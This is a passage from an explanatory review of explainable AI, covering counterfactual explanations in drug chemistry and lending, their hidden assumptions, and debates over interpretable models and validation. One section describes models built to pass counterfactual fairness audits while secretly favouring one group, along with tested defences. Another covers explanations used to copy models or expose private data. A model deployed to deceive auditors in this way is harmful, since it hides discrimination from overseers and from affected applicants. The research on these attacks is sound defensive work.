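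Lucic and colleagues wanted to know whether the explanations would promote trust. But learning that a model fails on unusual shops is a reason to trust it less for those shops and more for ordinary ones, and a single trust rating can't record both changes. A better test would check whether analysts relied on the right forecasts after seeing the explanations. The comparison is also weaker than a randomised one, because the researchers recruited the control group after the treatment group.

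### The smallest change to a molecule

Chemists who develop drugs often have a compound that is nearly right. For example, it may act on the disease but dissolve badly or fail to reach the brain. They want to know the smallest change to the molecule that would alter the predicted property. *MolExplain* (2026), which describes a tool for such predictions, points out that chemists can't afford to make and test every candidate in a large library.

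The search is harder than it is for a loan because a molecule can't change by a small fraction. An atom is either there or not, and each kind of atom forms only certain numbers of bonds. Wellawatte, Seshadri and White (2022), in *Model agnostic generation of counterfactual explanations for molecules*, get around this with SELFIES, a way of writing molecules as strings of symbols in which every string represents a molecule with a permitted number of bonds at each atom. Their method, MMACE, has four steps:

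1. It makes about 3,000 variants of the original string by deleting, replacing or inserting one or two symbols.
2. It measures how similar each variant is to the original. A program lists the small groups of atoms in each molecule, then divides the number that both molecules contain by the number that occur in at least one of them. If each molecule has 40 such groups and they share 30, the similarity is 30/50, or 0.6. Chemists call this Tanimoto similarity.
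3. It runs the model on every variant and keeps those with a different predicted class. For a numerical property, it keeps those whose prediction changes by at least a chosen amount, such as a tenfold change in solubility.
4. It sorts the remaining variants into clusters and returns the one most similar to the original from each cluster, so that the suggestions differ from one another.

In one example, a random forest predicted that a molecule with a carboxylic acid group would not cross the blood–brain barrier, which keeps many substances in the blood out of the brain. MMACE returned three counterfactuals. Two removed the acid group, and the third replaced it with an alcohol and lengthened a chain of carbon atoms. Wellawatte and colleagues concluded that the acid group was the reason for the prediction.

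The conclusion makes chemical sense, because carboxylic acids tend to carry a charge in the blood and charged molecules cross fatty membranes poorly. The third counterfactual is weaker evidence than the other two because it also changes the carbon chain. Wellawatte and colleagues also write that the molecule "would cross the blood–brain barrier if the carboxylic acid were removed", but they had shown only that the random forest would predict this.

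A molecule similar to the original doesn't always make a useful explanation. In a solubility test, Wellawatte and colleagues let the method use any symbol from the training data. It suggested a molecule containing a copper ion, and it could change the prediction just by giving atoms a charge. These suggestions were as similar to the original as a more ordinary one, but they gave a chemist little idea why the original didn't dissolve better. Wellawatte and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the symbols to nine common elements with almost no charged atoms. Even then, one suggestion contained a carbon-sulphur double bond, which is fairly uncommon in nature.

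A chemist also has to be able to make the molecule. MMACE can search PubChem, a public database of known compounds, instead of generating new ones, but the molecules it finds are less similar to the original. *Enhancing Chemical Explainability Through Counterfactual Masking* (2025) compared several methods and found a related trade-off. MMACE gave the most similar and varied molecules, while a method that replaces fragments of the molecule gave the ones that looked easiest to make.

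### Comparing explanations with what chemists know

Chemists can judge an explanation by checking it against established chemistry. *A graph neural network approach for molecule carcinogenicity prediction* used counterfactuals to examine a model that predicts whether a substance causes cancer. Removing an iodine atom from one molecule lowered the predicted risk, and adding a nitroso group raised it. Chemists already associated iodine and nitroso groups with toxicity, so these results are some evidence that the model had learned real chemistry.

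Other researchers have asked chemists directly, but not about counterfactuals. *Fragment-Wise Interpretability in Graph Neural Networks via Molecule Decomposition and Contribution Analysis* (2025) had chemists compare eight methods' explanations of solubility. In *DISSOLVR* (2026), 22 chemists judged 15 solubility predictions before and after reading explanations. Their trust rose in 23.6% of cases and fell in 10.3%.

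These tests favour explanations that match what chemists already believe. An explanation that pointed to an unknown effect might get a low rating, and a familiar one might persuade chemists to accept a wrong prediction.

Lamens and Bajorath (2025), in *Contrastive explanations for machine learning predictions in chemistry*, used known answers to explain a model's mistakes. Their model predicted whether a compound was selective, meaning at least 100 times more potent at one type of dopamine receptor than at another. It mislabelled some compounds that were selective for the D4 receptor as non-selective. They treated the wrong label as the fact and the correct one as the foil, much as in the sales forecasts.

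MolCE swaps a molecule's core or side groups for alternatives from other known compounds, then measures how far the predicted probabilities shift towards the foil, using the formula from Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues. The cores that shifted the prediction most towards the correct label contained piperazine, a ring with two nitrogen atoms, linked to another ring containing nitrogen. Piperazine occurred in 65% of the D4-selective compounds in the data and 43% of the non-selective ones. The model had apparently learned to associate this pattern with selectivity and so misclassified selective compounds that lacked it. A chemist who knows this can be more sceptical when the model classifies a compound without piperazine as non-selective.

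### Testing a counterfactual in the laboratory

A stronger test is to make the suggested molecule and measure it. In *Mitigating Molecular Aggregation in Drug Discovery With Predictive Insights From Explainable AI*, Sturm, Teufel and colleagues (2025) did this for molecules that clump together in solution. The clumps can disrupt proteins indiscriminately, so a compound may look like a promising drug when it isn't.

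Their model correctly predicted that clioquinol would clump. One of its counterfactuals was methylclioquinol, which has a methyl group in place of the hydrogen on clioquinol's hydroxyl group. Nobody had tested whether it clumped. The researchers made it and measured particle size by shining light through solutions of both compounds at ten concentrations. The clioquinol particles grew much larger at higher concentrations, while the methylclioquinol particles barely changed, as the model had predicted.

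This is direct evidence about nature, but it concerns one molecule. The model correctly classified 82% of a balanced test set, but only 68% of 58 drugs from other studies. It predicted that 39 of those drugs would not clump, but 15 of them did. If that error rate applied to counterfactuals, a prediction of "no clumping" would be right about 62% of the time, so one success could easily be luck.

The experiment also doesn't explain the result. The methyl group stops the hydroxyl group from donating a hydrogen bond and makes the molecule bulkier, and Sturm and colleagues suggest that both may matter. A chemist could try to separate the two effects by testing a compound that lacks the hydroxyl group but has no extra bulk. The experiment didn't test whether methylclioquinol keeps clioquinol's useful effects, as a replacement drug would need to.

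### Why an explanation of the model is a hypothesis about nature

A counterfactual shows that changing the molecule changes the model's output. The real property changes in the same way only if the model is also right about the new molecule, which may be unlike anything in its training data.

Teufel, Leinweber and Friederich (2025), in *Improving Counterfactual Truthfulness for Molecular Property Prediction through Uncertainty Quantification*, call a counterfactual truthful if it meets this stricter requirement. For a numerical property, they calculate the error for each molecule, ε = |y − ŷ|, where y is the true value and ŷ is the predicted value. The counterfactual is truthful if its interval, from y′ − ε′ to y′ + ε′, doesn't overlap the original molecule's.

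Suppose the original molecule has a true value of 2.0 and a prediction of 2.2, so its interval is 1.8 to 2.2. The model predicts 3.5 for the counterfactual. If the counterfactual's true value is 3.2, its interval is 2.9 to 3.5 and it is truthful. If its true value is 2.5, its interval is 1.5 to 3.5 and the counterfactual is not truthful, because the error is too large compared with the real change.

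Checking whether a counterfactual is truthful requires the true property value for molecules that nobody has made. Teufel and colleagues therefore chose a property that a program can calculate from the structure. They tried every single edit to each molecule and kept the ten with the largest predicted change. With their best method of estimating uncertainty, about 95% of these counterfactuals were truthful, and removing the more uncertain ones raised the share by about five percentage points.

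Results are likely to be worse on real measurements, because the model predicted the calculated property almost perfectly. The uncertainty estimates also correlated with the model's errors at 0.58 on that property, but at only 0.15 on laboratory measurements of a similar one. The filter made mistakes even on the calculated property. For benzoic acid, it kept an unusual molecule whose value the model had predicted badly, and for aspirin, it removed the top suggestion although the prediction was highly accurate.

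A model can also miss a change that matters in reality. *GraphCliff* (2025) describes two compounds whose potency differs about 31-fold, although their only structural difference is that one has a CH₂ group where the other has a carbon atom double-bonded to oxygen. Standard neural networks for molecules can give such a pair almost identical internal representations, and a search for counterfactuals would then miss one of the most informative changes a chemist could make.

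Even correct predictions may rest on a coincidence in the data. *Interpreting the Black Box*, a review of explanation methods in drug research, warns that the associations they find are correlations in the training data, not biological causes. In Lamens and Bajorath's data, for example, a ring called pyrroline occurred in 31% of the compounds selective for the D2 receptor and about 10% of the others. But that 31% was only nine of the 29 D2-selective compounds, and 24 of the 29 belonged to six families of closely related compounds. The ring may affect selectivity, or chemists may have made many variants of a few molecules that contained it.

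### A surprising change or a reliable one

A chemist can use an explanation that is probably wrong. If two of ten suggested changes lead to better compounds, the chemist has two new candidates and eight other measurements that could improve the model. A borrower who follows one suggestion for five years and is refused again has gained very little. Borrowers therefore need advice with a safety margin, while chemists may prefer to spend part of their budget on suggestions the model is unsure about. Chemists still need reasonable odds of success, because making a compound can be slow and expensive.

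Sturm and colleagues found a pattern that might be worth such a test. In their model, urea groups often counted towards a prediction that a molecule would clump, while thiourea groups, which have sulphur in place of oxygen, often counted against it. Neither group was notably more common in one class of the training data, and the researchers knew of no earlier report of the effect. Thioureas had the opposite effect on the prediction when they were next to a group that draws electrons away from them. A chemist could test this by making pairs of molecules that differ only in whether they have oxygen or sulphur at that position, with and without such a neighbour, and measuring which ones clump.

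## Risks of giving explanations in high-stakes decisions

A chemist who acts on a misleading explanation may waste one experiment, but a borrower who does so can lose years. An explanation can mislead people even if it accurately describes the model.

### Assumptions behind the advice

In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) examine counterfactuals and American reason codes together because both include only a few features. They argue that such explanations are useful only if four assumptions hold.

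A contrastive explanation can mislead people when the action they take to change one feature also changes another. Suppose the lender tells the applicant that an income of 50 thousand would have been enough, and the applicant finds a new job that pays exactly that. Their time in the job drops to zero, so their score is −0.4 and the lender refuses again. They would have needed 58 thousand. The explanation was correct, but it didn't mention that their time in the job had to stay the same. A causal method such as Karimi and colleagues' could allow for this, provided someone had specified how changing jobs affects the other features.

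Another assumption is that the data provide a common scale for comparing features. The usual scale divides each change by the feature's spread among past cases, which may not reflect how much effort the change takes. A year in the job might equal $5,000 of income on one lender's scale and $10,000 on another's, so the two could give the same person different advice. Barocas and colleagues think it would be better to measure the money, time or effort each change takes. But that varies from person to person, and a lender could estimate it only by learning about each applicant's health, family and plans. They call this an autonomy paradox, because the lender would have to intrude on people's privacy to give them more control over their lives. Asking applicants which changes they could make is less intrusive, although they may not think of every constraint.

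The third assumption is that an explanation can ignore the rest of a person's life. "Stay in your job for five more years" is poor advice for someone who needs to move to a job with better health insurance. A higher income, however, has benefits far beyond the loan.

Finally, the explanations assume a model that is stable and monotonic and has only two outcomes. Retraining can make advice invalid before the applicant has had time to follow it. If the model isn't monotonic, people can overshoot. Barocas and colleagues imagine a model that favours people with two to four years in their job but not those with five or more. Lenders also set interest rates as well as approving or rejecting applications, so the change needed to get a loan at a high rate may differ from the one needed to get a low rate.

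Developers can satisfy part of the last assumption by training a monotonic model and stating which interest rate the explanation refers to. The third assumption is much harder to satisfy. All four matter most when the explanation is used as advice rather than as grounds for a complaint.

### Choosing among true explanations

The lender can explain the same refusal in several ways, all of them true of its formula.

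| Method | Main reason for the refusal |
|---|---|
| Largest negative term in the score | Debt ratio |
| Comparison with applicants who narrowly passed | Years in job |
| Comparison with all applicants | Income |
| Smallest change that leads to approval | Years in job |
| Single change that comes closest to an approved customer | Debt ratio |

If the lender mentions only years in the job, the applicant won't learn that debt took 2.4 points off the score. A lender that also issued the applicant's credit card has a reason not to mention the debt, because it earns interest on it. If the lender sells debt consolidation loans, it might mention only the debt to sell those loans. Barocas and colleagues warn that partial explanations give lenders a new kind of power. For example, a lender could describe the changes that lead to the interest rate it profits from most.

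There can be many explanations to choose from, as Ignatiev and colleagues' long lists for credit data showed. Amgoud and Cooper distinguish necessary reasons, which are concise but may not exist, from sufficient reasons, which always exist but can be numerous when features have many possible values. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, also note that different explanation methods may give inconsistent results. In the table, the methods give different results because they address different questions. With a complicated model, results may also differ because some of them are wrong, and a borrower has no way to detect this.

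Selecting which features to mention can also hide discrimination. Suppose the constant in the lender's formula is really +0.5, but the model subtracts a point for applicants from one ethnic group. The refused applicant belongs to that group and would otherwise have scored 0 and got the loan. "Five more years in the job" is still a valid counterfactual, and a method that leaves out features people can't change will never mention ethnicity. Barocas and colleagues worry that such explanations could make people believe the outcome was under their control. They suggest that explanations meant to justify a decision may need to disclose the features that are hardest to change.

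### Models trained to pass an audit

A dishonest lender could design the model itself to deceive an auditor. The auditor might check whether rejected men and women need equally large changes to get approval. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) showed that a model can pass this check while its owner offers one group a much easier route to approval.

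Methods such as DiCE and that of Wachter and colleagues start from a person's record and improve the suggested change step by step. With a neural network, this search may stop at a change that is better than any similar one but much larger than necessary. Slack and colleagues trained networks for which the ordinary search suggested large changes for both groups, but found a much smaller change if the model's owner slightly adjusted the record first. The owner could make this adjustment only for the favoured group, and an auditor running the ordinary search would find that the suggested changes were nearly equal in size for both groups.

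The table shows the average costs for a model that predicted whether American communities had violent crime. The protected group was communities with a Black majority.

| Search method | Protected group | Other group | Other group, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' | 35.7 | 35.3 | 1.8 |
| A version that changes fewer features | 54.2 | 52.1 | 22.6 |
| A version guided by typical cases | 22.4 | 22.7 | 8.5 |
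| DiCE | 49.6 | 42.6 | 9.6 |

On German credit data, the adjustment roughly halved the cost. The manipulated models were at most 3.3 percentage points less accurate than ordinary ones, so an accuracy test would probably not expose them.

Slack and colleagues built these models themselves, so the experiment shows that an owner could do this, but not that any lender has done it. The owner also has to know which search the auditor will use. Slack and colleagues think this is realistic because auditing methods are often public, but they did not test whether a model trained to fool one search would fool another.

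The manipulation works only if the search misses a small change that exists. A solver that proves it has found the smallest change, like the one Ustun and colleagues used for linear models, should therefore reveal the unequal treatment. Slack and colleagues also call for explanations with such guarantees. The invented lender couldn't use this manipulation, because a step-by-step search on a linear formula doesn't get stuck before it reaches the smallest change.

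### What explanations reveal

A lender that gives several explanations has less opportunity to pick a convenient one, but it also reveals more of its model. Barocas and colleagues point out that a varied set of counterfactuals, or a tool for trying out changes, could let outsiders reconstruct the whole model. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, review 25 studies in which attackers used explanations for one of three purposes:

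- to copy the model
- to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data
- to reconstruct private information about a person

Copying the model is the most studied risk. A single explanation that gives the exact effect of a small change in each feature reveals every weight in a linear model. For a network that recognises handwritten digits, ten such explanations were enough to make a copy with 95% accuracy, while the same attack using only the network's labels needed 1,000 queries. More recently, *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) tested attacks on models made of decision trees. On data about reoffending, its new attack needed fewer counterfactuals than two earlier ones to reach perfect agreement with a random forest.

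Oksuz and colleagues caution that many studies change other parts of the attack when they add explanations, so the explanations' effect is hard to isolate. They consider a study by Yan and colleagues a cleaner comparison. In that study, explanations raised the copied model's accuracy by 1.25 to 9.25 percentage points, depending on the image dataset.

The other two purposes put individuals at risk. A model's predictions may have higher confidence for records it was trained on, which places those records further from the decision boundary. An unusually large suggested change is therefore a hint that the person's record was in the training data. If the data came from patients with a particular disease, this could reveal the person's diagnosis.

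An explanation can also reveal the input it explains. If someone steals a letter stating that the applicant's income earned 1.5 points, and knows that the lender gives 0.05 points per thousand, they can work out that the applicant earns 30 thousand. In several of the attacks, the attacker learns from explanations of their own data, then applies what they learned to a leaked explanation of somebody else's. Limiting the number of queries doesn't protect the person whose explanation leaked. Withholding explanations isn't a complete defence either, because attackers can produce their own from the model's outputs.

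Copying a model mainly harms the company that owns it. A borrower who was refused a loan gains little by accepting a worse explanation to protect the company's trade secret, but has good reason to want the refusal letter kept private.

### The case for models that people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. She uses "black box" to mean a model that is either secret or too complicated to understand.

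Rudin's first premise is that complexity often adds no accuracy. COMPAS, a proprietary system used in American bail and parole decisions, uses more than 130 factors. Rudin compares it with a three-rule model that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two are about equally accurate. This is strong evidence against assuming that accuracy requires complexity, but it comes from tabular data with meaningful features. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains on images, although she thinks developers can make parts of those models interpretable without losing accuracy.

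Rudin also argues that explanations can't be fully faithful, since a perfect copy of the model's behaviour would make the original unnecessary. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. It can also match the model's outputs while relying on different variables. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that used race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race beyond its correlations with age and criminal history.

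This premise applies more to approximations such as LIME than to counterfactuals, which anyone with access to the model can check by running it on the changed input. Rudin still considers counterfactuals insufficient. "You would have qualified with $1,000 less debt" gives the smallest change in the data, but the easiest change for a particular person may depend on facts that aren't in the data.

Explanations may leave out too much. In one of Cynthia Rudin's examples, the heat map for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the heat map for "transverse flute", so neither shows why the network chose one label over the other. Contrastive methods partly address this by removing whatever supports both labels equally.

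Rudin's last two premises concern the people who use the model. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, so judges have to account for it themselves, and she suspects that many don't know this. People also make mistakes when filling in long questionnaires. If each of 130 entries has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

Companies object that they couldn't profit from an interpretable model because anyone could copy it. Others fear that people would game it, for example by paying off a bank loan with money borrowed from a relative, which lowers their recorded debt but not what they owe. Rudin replies that a system people can game was probably badly designed, since a better credit score should require better creditworthiness. That is a sound aim, but lenders can't observe creditworthiness directly and have to rely on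 proxies. Rudin acknowledges that interpretable models can take more work and expertise to build.

Even when a model is readable, someone still has to choose which reason to give. The invented lender's formula is about as simple as a model can be, yet it yielded three different main reasons for one refusal. If the lender published the formula, though, the applicant could check all three.

### Validation instead of explanation

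In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current methods are unlikely to deliver, for individual patients, the benefits people expect from explanations: clinicians' trust, transparent decisions and less bias. They argue that thoroughly validating the model is a more direct way to achieve these goals.

A central premise is that clinicians often can't tell whether an explanation of a single case is sound, so they fall back on intuition. A heat map over a lung, for example, shows which area influenced the prediction but not what in that area mattered. The location may also be wrong. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* tested seven heat map methods, and all located signs of disease significantly worse than human experts. Cinà and colleagues reply that the premise holds mainly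 for images. In a health record, a feature such as blood glucose has a clear meaning, so a doctor can judge whether it makes sense as a reason for the prediction.

Critics also think a bad explanation can be worse than none. *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, by Babic and colleagues, calls the false impression of understanding a black box "ersatz understanding", a phrase quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*. The dermatology study, in which persuasive reasons led laypeople to accept wrong diagnoses, supports this concern. *To explain or not to explain?* adds that clinicians may mistake a correlation in an explanation for a cause. Cinà and colleagues answer that researchers also misuse p-values, and that the remedy is to train them better rather than abandon significance tests. But their argument holds only if training prevents the mistakes, and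 they offer no experiment showing that it does.

The remaining premise is that validation can show that a tool works even if nobody knows why, as with some drugs. Cinà and colleagues agree that explanations can't replace validation but see no need to choose between them. Trials are slow and expensive, and their participants may not resemble ordinary patients. Explanations could help developers discard an implausible model before a trial.

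The invented pneumonia model shows why both validation and explanations are useful. The model would look excellent when tested on more scans from its own hospital, because every patient with pneumonia there has a marker on the scan. At a hospital without markers, a scan with a shadow on the lung would score −2, and the model would miss every case. Validation there would expose the fault without any explanation. If the second hospital marked its scans the same way, the model would pass validation again, but a counterfactual that removed the marker would reveal the problem. Rudin describes a real network that had picked up the word "portable" on X-rays.

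Ghassemi doesn't reject this use of explanations. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, an article on one of her talks, explanations can and should help people audit and monitor AI systems. The main disagreement is therefore about showing explanations to clinicians while they treat patients.

### Evidence for and against each option

Miller's review brought contrastive explanation to AI researchers, but in the later paper *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) objects that when a program recommends an answer and explains why it beats the alternatives, the explanation only supports the program's own recommendation. A doctor who suspects heart failure can find out why the program rejected that diagnosis, but not what evidence might support it.

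His alternative, evaluative AI, does not have to recommend anything. The user proposes options, and the program gives the evidence for and against each. For the patient with a fever and a cough, it would report that the cough is consistent with heart failure and that the lack of ankle swelling counts against it. It would do the same for pneumonia and bronchitis, and the doctor would decide. Miller argues that this suits the way experts think, because they use intuition to pick a few likely options and then look for evidence about each. He recommends it for important, infrequent decisions that people have time to consider.

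Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested a version based on the weight of evidence. In its standard form, this is

log [P(evidence | hypothesis) / P(evidence | hypothesis is false)]

Suppose 80% of patients with pneumonia have a fever, compared with 20% of other patients. The ratio is 4, and its natural logarithm gives the fever a weight of 1.39. The weight is positive, so a fever is evidence for pneumonia. If 30% of patients with heart failure have no ankle swelling, compared with 90% of other patients, the weight is −1.10, so the absence of swelling is evidence against heart failure.

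In the experiments by Le and colleagues, people made more accurate decisions with this approach than with a recommendation, or with an explanation alone, and they relied on the AI less. They were also slightly more likely to underuse the AI when it could have helped. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) notes that weighing the evidence also takes more mental effort, and that people may prefer a simple recommendation.

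### Safeguards, tested and untested

Slack and colleagues tried three defences against manipulated models, mainly on the crime data. Adding random noise to each record before the search was the most effective. It cut the hidden advantage from about 20-fold to 1.2-fold and lowered the manipulated model's accuracy to 75.3%, which would make the model less attractive to a dishonest owner. Restricting the search to fewer features also worked. Using a smaller network reduced the advantage, but accuracy fell from 80% to 72%.

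Defences against model copying have had mixed results. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) tested FaithfulDefense, a method that gives explanations that are always faithful but help a copier as little as possible. In some tests, these explanations helped a copier hardly more than no explanation did. Perturbing the explanations is a much weaker defence. It changed the copy's accuracy by at most 0.65 percentage points in one study reviewed by Oksuz and colleagues, who conclude that no defence works against every attack.

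To reduce overreliance, a program can make people commit to an answer before they see its recommendation. Miller describes experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures slightly reduced overreliance but did not significantly improve overall performance. Participants also liked these measures least.

Most of the legal proposals are still only arguments, and none of the papers described here tests its proposal. Barocas and colleagues want lenders to disclose how they generate explanations, and they suggest a legal duty to act in the borrower's interest, like the one lawyers have towards clients. Wachter and colleagues want the law to treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that an applicant who made the changes it describes would get the loan even if the model had changed. Rudin considers banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs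 equally well. A weaker rule would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

Barocas and colleagues also want researchers to study what people do after they receive an explanation. They suggest starting with records of applicants who were refused and later succeeded, because these would show what changes borrowers managed to make.
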